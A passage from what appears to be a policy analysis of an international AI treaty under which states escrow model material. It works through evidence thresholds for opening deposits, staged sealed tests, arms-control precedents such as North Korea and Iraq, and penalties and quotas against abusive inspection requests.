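B could also manipulate the triggers. It might flood A's cloud service with requests to create an unusual pattern, or break into A's systems and cause the accident that leads to an opening. Somebody would have to decide whether an outsider had staged the event, so a rule that looks automatic may still need a person to apply it. A fair lottery is much harder to manipulate because the draw doesn't depend on what either side does.

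### Experts who answer to no government

Experts can deal with tricks that the drafters of a fixed rule did not foresee. They may also judge well as a group. If each of 60 experts independently had a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, the chance that a majority (at least 31) would be right is about 93%. But experts will often rely on the same evidence. If they all read one misleading intelligence summary from B, they may all make the same mistake, however large the panel is.

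An independent panel is also hard to hold to account. If its experts wrongly open A's deposit, A may lose a valuable secret, but the experts risk little more than their reputations, and A's citizens cannot vote them out. A would therefore care a lot about who chose them.

In its call for applicants, the European Commission says that at least four fifths of the panel's 60 experts should be nationals of EU countries or of close European partners. That leaves at most 12 places for the rest of the world. The quota may suit a regulator supervising its own market, but neither the United States nor China would accept a similar one that favoured the other.

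Finding independent people would also be difficult. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many of the people best able to read A's training code will have worked for an AI company or hope to do so. The EU bans panel members from working for AI companies during their term, but the term lasts only two years, so an expert could be thinking about the next job while serving.

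Scholefield and colleagues suggest using experts who answer to governments. Under their treaty, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. Each government could hold its own institute responsible, but an institute that depends on its government for money may be as reluctant as that government to offend a powerful ally.

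A better compromise would let the panel start a sealed test but let the council stop it. A majority of the experts would choose a test from the list that A accepted when it joined and would publish their reasons, leaving out any secrets. The test would go ahead unless three quarters of the council, excluding A, voted to block it. No government would have to accuse A, and any government that wanted to protect A would have to vote to block the test despite the experts' published reasons.

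Neither a panel nor a lottery should be able to order the release of a readable copy. Nobody could hold a government responsible for a panel's mistake, and a lottery would eventually pick a state that had done nothing wrong.

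## How much evidence should justify opening

Whoever decides whether to open escrowed material must do so before knowing whether State A broke the treaty, because the purpose of opening it is to find out. Requiring proof first would therefore rule out every opening, but opening material on any suspicion would expose the secrets of many compliant states. The right standard depends on how much harm an unnecessary opening would do.

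### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that A has committed a violation, judged on everything the council knows. Opening a compliant state's deposit causes a loss *L*, mainly from exposed secrets. Opening a violator's deposit brings a benefit *B*, the value of exposing the violation. (*B* is a quantity here and has nothing to do with State B.) If leaving the deposit sealed counts as zero, the average gain from opening it is

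*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Only the ratio of *L* to *B* matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a secret. A council member who thinks exposing one violator is worth four needless tests can set *L* to 1 and *B* to 4, and should vote for a sealed test when *p* is above 20%.

Suppose that 5% of states in A's position break the treaty. An allegation like State B's arises in 80% of violations, but also in 10% of compliant cases, perhaps because an informant misunderstood something. Of 1,000 such states, 50 are violators, of which 40 face an allegation. Of the 950 compliant states, 95 face one too. The probability that an accused state is a violator is therefore

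40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

The council should order the sealed test because the 30% chance that the allegation is true exceeds the 20% threshold, even though seven in ten accused states have done nothing wrong. A readable copy exposes far more than a sealed test. If *L* is 4 and *B* is still 4, the threshold is 50%, and the same allegation falls well short of it.

An *L* of 4 also favors State B. In the earlier example on refusal, the loss from a readable copy was 50 times the loss from a sealed test. With an *L* of 50, the threshold would be 93%.

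The strength of a piece of evidence is how often it appears in violations divided by how often it appears in compliant cases. For State B's allegation, this ratio is 80 to 10, or 8. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so 1 to 19 becomes 8 to 19, which is again a probability of about 30%. The table uses invented losses and benefits to show how strong the evidence must be to justify each kind of opening when the starting probability of a violation is 5%.

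| Opening | *L* | *B* | Open if *p* is above | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar entry | 0.1 | 2 | 5% | About 1 |
| Sealed test | 1 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| Supervised reading of training code | 2 | 4 | 33% | 10 |
| Readable copy, low estimate of loss | 4 | 4 | 50% | 19 |
| Readable copy, high estimate of loss | 50 | 4 | 93% | 238 |

At a ratio of 1, the council needs no allegation, so random checks of single calendar entries are reasonable. At the other end, almost no intelligence report is 238 times more likely if the accused is guilty than if innocent.

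The starting probability matters as much as the allegation. If it were 1% instead of 5%, State B's allegation would raise it only to about 7%; if it were 20%, the allegation would raise it to 67%. Governments will disagree about the starting probability, and a state with many enemies will face a high one. A treaty could avoid that argument by setting a threshold for the strength of the new evidence instead. For a sealed test, the evidence would have to be about five times as likely if the accused had violated the treaty as if it had complied, whoever the accused was. Nobody can measure such ratios exactly, but the rule would at least stop a council from opening a deposit on reputation alone.

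### Opening in stages

A sealed test produces new evidence as well as using up the old. Suppose it exposes nine in ten violators and wrongly fails 2% of compliant states. Of the 40 violators facing an allegation, 36 fail. Of the 95 compliant states, about two fail. A state that fails is therefore a violator with a probability of

36 / (36 + 1.9) ≈ 95%

and a state that passes is a violator with a probability of only about 4%.

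If a council released copies without testing first, it would expose the technology of 95 compliant states to catch 40 violators. Testing first would put only about two compliant states at risk. It would also clear the rest, which would otherwise remain under an unresolved allegation.

A failed test does not automatically justify going further, because the test has already provided most of the benefit. Once everyone knows that A's records are false, a readable copy might add only 0.5 to the council's gain. The threshold for release would then be 89% with an *L* of 4, and 99% with an *L* of 50. A failed test, at 95%, would meet the first threshold but not the second. The council should therefore consider at each stage what the next one would add, which in most cases will be too little to justify a release.

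Under existing treaties, inspectors are to proceed in this way, although the rules concern site visits. Under the Test-Ban Treaty, in the Centre for International Law's text, inspectors are to start with the least intrusive procedures wherever possible and use more intrusive ones only if they need more information to settle the concern. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors are to work in the least intrusive way that still does the job on time.

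The least intrusive stage is to ask State A for an explanation. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If State A's explanation did not satisfy State B, the custodian could open one calendar entry, then run a sealed test. Supervised reading would require a failed test or other strong new evidence.

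Using stages has drawbacks. In the example, four of the 40 violators pass the test, which ends the procedure for them. Each stage also discloses something, so the losses add up even if every step looks small. After a pass, *p* is slightly lower than it was before the allegation, so the council has a good reason to refuse a second test on the same evidence.

### What treaties accept as evidence

Under the Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring network, on "relevant technical information" that a state has gathered by its own technical means in line with international law, or on both. On this wording, a defector's account alone would not be enough. All members can obtain the network's raw data, so a neutral government can check the accuser's reading of a seismic signal. Before the council votes, the Director-General also passes on any other information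 that a member supplies about the event, so such an account might still reach the council as background.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not list acceptable sources of information. It requires states to provide "all appropriate information" behind their concern and to refrain from unfounded requests. When a state is only seeking clarification from another, the council can have a group of experts examine all the available data and write a factual report. The 12-hour limit leaves no time for such a report in a challenge inspection, but a deposit treaty with a longer deadline could make it a normal step.

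Scher and colleagues allow challenge inspections based on "credible information" but do not define "credible". Their draft relies heavily on national intelligence and on whistleblowers, whom it defines broadly enough to include contractors, suppliers and officials. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Nondisclosure agreements would not apply. An office within the treaty's technical staff would receive intelligence and analyse it for the council.

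In a dispute about training records, the strict Test-Ban rule would exclude the best evidence. Satellites can measure a data centre, but they cannot distinguish a training run on 4 trillion tokens from one on 2 trillion. The engineers who worked on the run are the most likely to know the difference. A deposit treaty should therefore admit human sources and control their influence through the evidence threshold for opening.

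The treaty should still copy the condition about international law. If files stolen from A's developer could justify an opening, the treaty would reward governments for breaking into AI companies. The intruder could also have planted false records among the files.

Scher and colleagues' draft protects whistleblowers who act in good faith. That is the right test for protection, but it doesn't help the council judge whether a report is true, since an honest engineer can be mistaken and the offer of asylum gives a dishonest one a reason to lie. A useful whistleblower gives details that others can check, such as the name of the data centre and the dates on which the run continued after its declared end.

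### North Korea, 1992–1994

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first declaration of nuclear material. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the country showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said that it came from a single operation in 1990. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from making it, and the two did not match. In a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993), IAEA head Hans Blix compared them to two odd gloves, which meant there had to be another pair somewhere. The analysis pointed to several operations and some undeclared plutonium, but could not show whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

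Blix said these discrepancies made the agency much more interested in information about two sites from a "third party", which Fischer identifies as the United States. In September 1992 agency officials visited a building that contained military equipment and appeared to have one storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed what looked like a waste store being covered with earth, shrubs and trees. Waste mattered because it is hard to hide, with each kilogram of plutonium leaving about 200 cubic metres of it.

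North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using a third party's information. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the pictures, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Blix first sought an informal visit, which he thought less dramatic, and formally requested a special inspection only on 9 February 1993. The agency's board of governors looked at the pictures in a closed session and backed him on 25 February without a vote. A former agency official recalls, in an account published by the American national laboratory PNNL, that the pictures were enough to persuade the board.

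The agency's agreement with North Korea allowed a special inspection if the state's information, including its explanations, was not adequate for the agency to do its job. The agency did not have to show that a violation was likely. A deposit treaty could use a similar standard for sealed tests, which would be met when independent evidence conflicts with A's records and A has had a fair chance to explain the conflict but has failed to do so. The accuser would not need to prove what A had done.

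Good evidence did not get inspectors into the two suspect sites in North Korea. On 12 March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April, and on 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" it to comply. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that made the fuel's history almost impossible to reconstruct. That October, it reached a deal with the United States that in practice delayed inspection of the two sites for at least five to seven years.

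The fuel was the kind of outside evidence needed to check a deposit. For AI, that evidence would include power records and logs held by suppliers. A treaty should require states to preserve this evidence from the moment a request arrives.

### Iraq, 2002–2003

American intelligence agencies set out their case against Iraq in an October 2002 estimate. The official inquiry later judged the estimate's assessments "all wrong" (OnTheIssues, *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, 2005). Two groups of inspectors were able to check many of the claims before the war. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, and a UN commission under Blix dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

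One claim was that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that specialists had gone through design documents, purchase records and committee minutes and learned that Iraqi engineers had set the tubes' original tolerances before 1987 by measuring imported rockets. The agency concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

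Another claim was that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The agency compared the documents behind this claim with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the documents were not authentic. They contained simple errors, such as a letter dated October 2000 that bore the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years, CNN (2003) reported.

The interpretation of satellite pictures was also disputed. The US Secretary of State told the Security Council that two pictures of a munitions depot showed trucks there for chemical decontamination. Blix (2003) pointed out in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions they showed could have been routine.

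The claims about biological weapons depended largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who proved to be a fabricator. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the inquiry called the agencies' reliance on him and their failure to scrutinise his claims the "primary reason" for their mistake.

Blix's commission carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq (Arms Control Association, *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*). By January 2003 inspectors had visited 13 places that American and British intelligence considered major concerns and had reported no sign of revived weapons work (Associated Press, *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*). They had still found no evidence of continued or resumed programmes when they withdrew on 18 March, the day before the war began (United Nations, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of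 Prohibited Weapons Programmes*, 2003). The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments.

Intelligence can still be worth acting on despite these failures. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, and Blix recalled that tips from a government had helped to uncover its nuclear work in 1991. The allegations justified inspections, which within about three months had exposed a forgery and undermined several other claims. But they were far too weak to justify a war, which could not be undone. A council that received similar evidence against A should likewise be willing to run a sealed test but not to release a copy.

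The inquiry also criticised the agencies for not making clear how much of their analysis relied on assumptions. In the terms used above, they presented their starting figure as though it were new evidence. Missing records can lead to the same mistake. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, but Blix warned against concluding that the agent existed. If A cannot find its logs for one week of training, the council has reason to ask questions, but the missing logs do not show that A was training a forbidden model.

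### When the source stays secret

State B may refuse to say how it learned about A's training run, since naming an informant could get that person killed. The council then has to allow for the possibility that the source is worthless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the source is another Curveball, who would tell the same story whatever A had done. The allegation would then arise in 82% of violations (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and in 19% of compliant cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), and the probability of a violation would be

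41 / (41 + 180.5) ≈ 19%

A small chance of fabrication lowers the probability of a violation from 30% to just below the threshold for a sealed test. The drop comes from the rise in false alarms, because there are 19 compliant states for every violator. A government that knowingly makes false allegations would have the same effect.

State B can recover some of this weight without naming anyone. It can show the evidence in private, as the IAEA did with the satellite pictures. It can also let a few members of the treaty's staff question its analysts. The staff could then tell the council whether the source saw the records or only heard about them, whether the source has been right before, and which details somebody else could verify. Blix told the Security Council that governments would share intelligence only if very few people saw it, so the group of staff would have to be small, and A would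 need some say in who was in it.

Inspectors in Iraq followed a stricter rule for their own conclusions. According to Blix, they could report only on evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly. They used intelligence to decide where to look. For a deposit, this suggests that a secret source could help justify a calendar entry or a sealed test, but the council should ignore it when deciding on anything more intrusive. By then the council would have the test result, which does not depend on anyone's trust in State B's informant.

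### Combining sources

The IAEA seldom has to rely on one report. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three kinds of information that the agency compares about once a year for each state: what the state declares, what inspectors measure, and everything else, including news reports and information from other governments. One of the agency's databases collects public material twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item by hand. Krawec suggests that AI verification could also combine public sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements. She thinks a public database is the easiest part to build, because researchers could start it without any government's consent. With such a database, a treaty's staff would have a file on A before anyone accused it.

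Agreement between independent sources quickly raises the probability of a violation. If a second source as good as State B's reported the same violation, the odds would rise from 8:19 to 64:19, a probability of about 77%. Even a much weaker clue, three times as likely in a violation as in a compliant case, would raise the probability from 30% to 56%.

If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 30%. Arab News reported that the forged Niger documents reached both British and American intelligence from a third country, so two governments could repeat the claim while relying on the same papers. Council members who hear an allegation from several allies of State B should ask where each ally got it. Allies may refuse to tell the council, but they should have to tell the staff, who could then count reports with a common origin as one.

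Checks that find nothing also count as evidence, but only if they would have detected a violation. If an inspector visits the alleged site and finds an empty field, the allegation becomes much weaker. Normal power use at A's data centre would hardly weaken it, because a run this small would not noticeably change the power use.

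## Deterring frivolous and politically motivated requests

In the worked example on evidence, about seven in ten of the states that faced an honest allegation had done nothing wrong. A request to open escrowed material is therefore not abusive just because the test finds nothing. If the treaty punished every mistaken accuser, states would soon stop making allegations, but without any penalties State B could misuse the procedure to harm State A.

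### Three kinds of bad request

A baseless request has no real evidence behind it. B may have misread a rumour, or may not care whether its story is true. A harassing request is meant to burden or embarrass A, often in retaliation for something A did earlier. Such a request can have some evidence behind it, because almost every large developer has gaps in its logs. The third kind uses an allegation as a pretext for learning A's secrets.

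A party that files a request to harass another benefits from the headlines on the day it files, and a party that wants to steal the material benefits when the custodian opens the deposit. A later penalty cannot undo either gain. Baseless requests are easier to deal with, because a treaty can let the custodian's staff return any request submitted without evidence.

British officials rehearsed an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention and saw how it could turn into spying. As Tucker recounts, the person playing the requesting state's observer had an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. When the hosts shut the observer in a small room, the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information. Real observers have weaker duties of secrecy than inspectors do. A sealed test needs no observer, because B's experts could examine the test program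 beforehand and receive the result afterwards without access to A's files.

To decide whether a request is abusive, a council would do better to examine the request than the requester's motives, because a hostile government can be right. The United States had strong political reasons to accuse North Korea in 1992, but its satellite pictures were good. The council can check whether B has offered new evidence and whether the opening B wants would settle the complaint. If B alleges that A used too much training data but asks to read A's training code, it is asking for more than its complaint requires.

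### What an abusive accuser pays under existing treaties

Three arms control treaties contain rules on who pays for an inspection or what happens to a state that abuses its right to one. These rules were written for site visits, so they apply to escrowed model material only by analogy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the weakest penalty. If the council's review finds that a state abused its right to request an inspection, Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires the council only to examine whether that state should bear any of the cost, so the state might owe nothing. The council may also take "appropriate measures", which the article does not list.

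A finding of abuse would be hard to obtain because it would need the council's usual two-thirds majority, so 14 of the 41 members could prevent it by abstaining. The article bars both parties from voting on whether to block an inspection, but does not repeat that ban for the review, so a requesting state with a seat could apparently vote on whether it had been abusive.

The Test-Ban Treaty is stricter. According to the Centre for International Law's text, if the council refuses a request because it is frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it may make the requesting state pay for the staff's preparations and suspend that state's rights to request inspections and to serve on the council. Falling short of the 30 votes needed for approval is not enough to trigger these penalties, since a request that wins 29 may be reasonable. The treaty sets no special majority for penalties,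 so the usual two thirds would apply, or 34 of 51 members, which is four more votes than approval requires.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which has kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America since the late 1960s, originally did not require anyone to judge the motive behind an inspection request. A member that suspected another could have the treaty's council arrange a special inspection, and the requesting state paid for it. The council could make the treaty's agency pay instead if the inspection report showed that the circumstances justified it. The same rule applied to an accused state that requested an inspection of itself to clear its name. Amendments in 1992 left special inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

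Charging for requests would do little to deter governments, especially from requesting sealed tests. The test described earlier, which repeats 1% of A's training run, would occupy a thousand chips for five hours and cost $10,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. Even a fee equal to the annual budget of the chemical weapons organisation, the OPCW, would be small compared with the value of a leading AI developer's methods.

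Powerful states may also decline to pay penalties. In *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Deutsch (2026) reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions. The Test-Ban Treaty partly addresses this problem by suspending a member's vote once it owes two full years of contributions. A deposit treaty could adopt the same rule and count unpaid penalties towards the debt.

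Suspending the right to make requests suits the offence better, because it removes the power the state misused. But it would leave B exposed if A cheated during the suspension, so B should still be able to send its evidence to an expert panel, which could start a test on its own authority. Losing a council seat would hurt the largest powers most, since they usually have one, but a council is also least likely to punish them.

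### How large the penalty should be

Let *F* be the total harm that a penalty does to the requesting state. An abusive state gains *g* from its request and has a chance *q* of a finding of abuse. The penalty deters it if the expected loss, *q* × *F*, is greater than the gain:

*F* > *g* / *q*

An honest state expects a benefit *b* from its request, but there is a chance *r* that the council will wrongly find it abusive. It will still come forward if

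*F* < *b* / *r*

If *g* is 2, *q* is 0.5, *b* is 3 and *r* is 0.2, the penalty must be more than 4 and less than 15. A penalty of 3 would be too small to deter abuse, and one of 20 would also deter honest accusers.

A suitable penalty exists only if *g*/*q* is smaller than *b*/*r*, which is the same as saying that

*q* / *r* > *g* / *b*

The left side measures how well the council tells abusive requests from honest ones. In the example it is 2.5, well above the 0.67 on the right. If the council cannot tell them apart well enough, a harsher penalty will not help, because it will deter honest accusers before it deters abusive ones.

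The table keeps the same *g* and *b* but changes the rule on who pays.

| Who pays the penalty | Chance that an abuser pays (*q*) | Chance that an honest accuser pays (*r*) | Suitable range for *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every requesting state | 100% | 100% | 2 to 3 |
| Any state whose request leads to a clean test | 98% | 72% | 2.0 to 4.2 |
| Any state that the council finds abusive | 50% | 20% | 4 to 15 |
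| The same, but the council shields powerful abusers | 10% | 20% | None |

The first row resembles the Tlatelolco rule before the council grants any exceptions. The second row uses the figures from the worked example on evidence, in which 97 of 135 honest allegations would have led to a clean test, and a compliant state that is falsely accused passes 98% of the time.

Neither of those rules requires anyone to judge the accuser's motives, but both penalize honest states heavily. With a penalty of 3, an honest accuser in the second row would lose an average of about 2.2, most of its expected benefit. In the third row, it would lose an average of only 1 with a penalty of 5. The council's judgement is therefore worth having if it is reasonably fair. If members vote to protect their friends, a small automatic fee is better.

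No penalty could protect a readable copy of the weights. If the copy were worth 100 to B, the penalty *F* would have to exceed 200 to deter B, but honest accusers would already stay silent at a penalty of 15. Only a limit on what a request can open would prevent B from gaining the copy.

### Limits on the number of requests

A quota can limit harassment without anyone having to decide whether a request is abusive. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. Neither side had to give a reason for an inspection or accuse the other of anything, but a side that used one for harassment had one fewer for the places it was worried about. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020,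 about as many as nine years of full quotas would allow (2 × 18 × 9 = 324).

The draft AI treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one member's territory, a number the council can change by majority vote. The cap protects the inspected state but does not limit requests by any one government, so a hostile one could ask for all 20. The draft's article on inspections contains no penalty for abuse, so the council's approval vote is the only other safeguard.

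A's friends could also misuse a cap. If they asked for 20 harmless inspections in January, B might have to wait until the following year. The draft's council could refuse those requests or raise the limit, but a treaty with automatic openings would have no such protection. The Test-Ban Treaty has a similar weakness, because no state has to accept two inspections at once and a single inspection can last up to 130 days. If a friendly inspection won the 30 votes it needs, it could delay a serious one for months.

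A treaty would need to limit both the number of tests each accuser may order and the total number run on each member's deposit. Suppose a treaty has 40 members, and each may order three sealed tests a year on any other member's deposit. If 39 members pooled their results on the remaining one, they would have 117 yes-or-no answers about it every year. A cap of 20 tests a year on each deposit would be much safer, although the tests would still have to come from the fixed list. No single state should be able to use up that cap.

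Disagreement over the size of a quota can also block a treaty. In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the number of inspections became the main public obstacle to a complete ban. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a yearly quota to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, which seemed to offer a way around the veto that the Soviet Union wanted over each inspection. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted about 20.

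In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year, and said that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. The United States came down to seven early in 1963, but Khrushchev, who regarded inspections as a cover for spying, would not go above three. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal and required no inspections.

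An invented example illustrates the two governments' disagreement. Suppose that 70 tremors a year in the Soviet Union could have been either earthquakes or explosions, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which tremors to inspect at random. Three inspections would have had about a 20% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven about a 42% chance. The difference mattered, but seismic evidence about where to inspect could have mattered as much.

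The two sides had also not agreed how large an area inspectors could search or how they would work there. The Soviet Union wanted to settle the number of inspections first. A deposit treaty should settle the scope and procedure of tests before their number, because governments can hardly judge whether seven tests are too many until they know what each one reveals. The treaty could also tie the quota to activity, perhaps one test for every ten large training runs a state declares, so that no leader has to defend a particular number at home.

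### Twenty-nine years without a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, disuse of challenge inspections has been a much bigger problem than abuse. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no state had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, and none appears to have done so since, as of early December 2026. The nearest thing in 2026 came in March, when France and others took the milder step of asking the OPCW's council to obtain clarification from another member, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows.

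States have had many grounds for complaint. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts 193 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and names Syria and Russia as the main sources of concern. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* put the number of breaches that Ukraine had reported since Russia's full-scale invasion at over 10,000. Ukraine asked the OPCW to help identify those responsible but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

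FDD's *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, attributes the disuse of challenge inspections largely to fear of retaliation and to the chance that the accused state will refuse access. Tucker's workshop identified other reasons in 2002. Evidence shown to the council would probably leak, which could expose an informant. Many governments would see a request made without prior private talks as a "slap in the face". The organisation also had no separate budget for challenge inspections, so each one would have meant fewer routine visits.

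*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes a 2013 council decision on Syria that told the staff to inspect any site that a member linked to the country's chemical weapons programme. The organisation's head could turn down an unwarranted request, but the council had no power to stop an inspection. No state made such a request either. If governments avoid even a procedure that the council cannot block, the voting rule is probably not what holds them back.

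Trapp, a former OPCW official, thinks that governments saw too much political risk in the formal procedure and feared that a failed inspection would damage it. They relied instead on missions that Syria had agreed to. But members had never negotiated terms of reference for these missions, and the missions depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, so critics could accuse them of bias. Avoiding the formal procedure did not keep politics out of the investigation, and it left the investigators with weaker rules with which to defend their work.

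The penalty calculation can be extended to cover these pressures. Let *c* be the cost of making an accusation, apart from any penalty under the treaty. An honest state will make a request only if

*b* > *c* + *r* × *F*

With *b* at 3, political pressure (*c*) of 3 is enough to deter an honest accuser even if the treaty has no penalty. The same *c* would also deter an abuser that stood to gain only 2, which may be why the convention has no record of abusive challenge inspections. But *c* is higher for a government that trades with the accused state than for one that is already its enemy, so political pressure may silence the accusers that other governments would find most credible.

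A procedure also becomes harder to carry out when it goes unused. By May 2025, 51 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors would use, and 107 had given the OPCW no information on radio frequencies. Most inspectors can serve for only seven years, so many have trained for a challenge inspection and left without seeing one. A custodian that never ran a sealed test would have similar trouble, because its software would be old and its staff would only have practised.

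### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022 Russia made a complaint under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention that many governments considered an abuse of the procedure. The article lets a member complain to the UN Security Council if it believes another member has broken the treaty. Russia alleged that the United States was supporting military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

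Russia called a formal meeting of the convention's members, which ended in September without agreement. In October it lodged the first complaint under Article VI and proposed that the Security Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes and no veto, so it failed on both counts.

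The same opinions could have produced a different result under the chemical weapons rule. Blocking an investigation would have taken three quarters of the 15 members, or 12 votes. Russia, as the accuser, and the United States, as the accused, could not have voted, leaving 13 voters. Since China supported Russia, Britain and France would have needed all ten of the abstaining governments to join them. Some of those governments might have voted differently if abstaining had helped Russia, but the investigation would have gone ahead if even one of the 12 had been absent.

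The vote also suggests that such a complaint would be hard to punish. Article VI contains no penalty, but suppose the Council could have declared the complaint abusive by a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. Britain and France would have needed eight of the ten governments that had just declined to take a position. Governments that will not vote on an investigation are unlikely to vote to condemn the state that asked for it, so *q* in the penalty calculation is small. If *q* were 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 20 to deter an abuser that gains 2.

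Any benefit Russia got from publicity came before the vote, and a refusal to investigate did little to reverse it because Russia could present the refusal as a cover-up. When the accusation concerns a training run, a quick sealed test might serve accused state A better than a long debate. If A's records passed, A could publish the result within days, and B would have little left to argue. A laboratory visit could expose much more than a sealed test, so Ukraine had better reasons to resist an investigation than A would.

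### Abuse against disuse

Suppose that a treaty has 40 members, of which 5% are violators, and that honest allegations arise at the rates used earlier (80% of violators and 10% of compliant states). Honest accusers would then request tests of 1.6 violators and 3.8 compliant states on average. If testing a violator is worth 4 and a needless test costs 1, the net benefit is

(1.6 × 4) − (3.8 × 1) = 2.6

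Three abusive tests would be enough to cancel this benefit, so abuse is a serious concern even when each test does little harm. But this calculation leaves out deterrence. If the prospect of a test stops even one state from cheating, and preventing a violation is worth at least as much as exposing one, the benefit rises to at least 6.6. A treaty would provide none of this benefit if its members never made requests.

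Fear of abuse can keep states out of a treaty even where no abuse has occurred. According to FDD, one reason Israel has signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention is concern about challenge inspections at its nuclear sites. Strong safeguards may therefore persuade more states to join. These safeguards should limit what an opening reveals and how often openings can happen, rather than impose large penalties for abuse, which would add to the pressures that already keep honest governments from raising concerns.

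A yearly quota, like the one for inspections in New START, could make requests routine. Each member could have the right to open two entries a year in any other member's calendar of training activity without giving a reason. The evidence threshold for a single entry was low enough to allow this. Even if all 39 of A's partners used their full quotas, they would see only 78 of its roughly 28,800 entries a year. B could use one of its two requests to look at the thirtieth day of the disputed run, and A could not tell whether B suspected it or was just using its quota. A sealed test would still require evidence and carry a moderate penalty for abuse, but by the time B requested one, it might have a false entry to show the council.

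## How the inspected state can contest an opening

Quotas, penalties and evidence thresholds will stop many bad requests to open State A's escrowed material, but some will get through, so A needs its own ways to object. It might explain itself before the council decides, speak at the council's meeting, limit what the custodian opens, comment on the findings or claim a remedy afterwards. Most existing rules on such objections concern site visits, so they apply to a deposit only by analogy.

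### Explaining before the decision

Under the Test-Ban Treaty, a state with a suspicion should try to clear it up before it requests an inspection. In the Centre for International Law's text, a state that receives a question directly from another member must answer within 48 hours. If the question goes through the council, the exchange can take 96 hours, because the council has a day to forward the question and another day to pass on the answer. A state that finds the answer inadequate can ask again and then call a council meeting. The accused state may attend that meeting even if it has no seat on the council.

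The accuser may skip all this and request an inspection at once. The accused state then has 72 hours to explain itself. If the explanation satisfies the accuser, it can withdraw the request, in which case the council does not vote.

A convincing explanation from the inspected state can keep a deposit sealed. In the earlier example, B's allegation raised the probability of a violation to about 30%, above the 20% threshold for a sealed test. Suppose compliant states can give a convincing explanation twice as often as violators. If A gives one, the odds of a violation fall from 8:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%, and the council should leave the deposit sealed.

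Three days may be too short for this, because A's government would have to question a private developer, whose engineers would have to search months of logs. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows five days, which would suit a deposit better.

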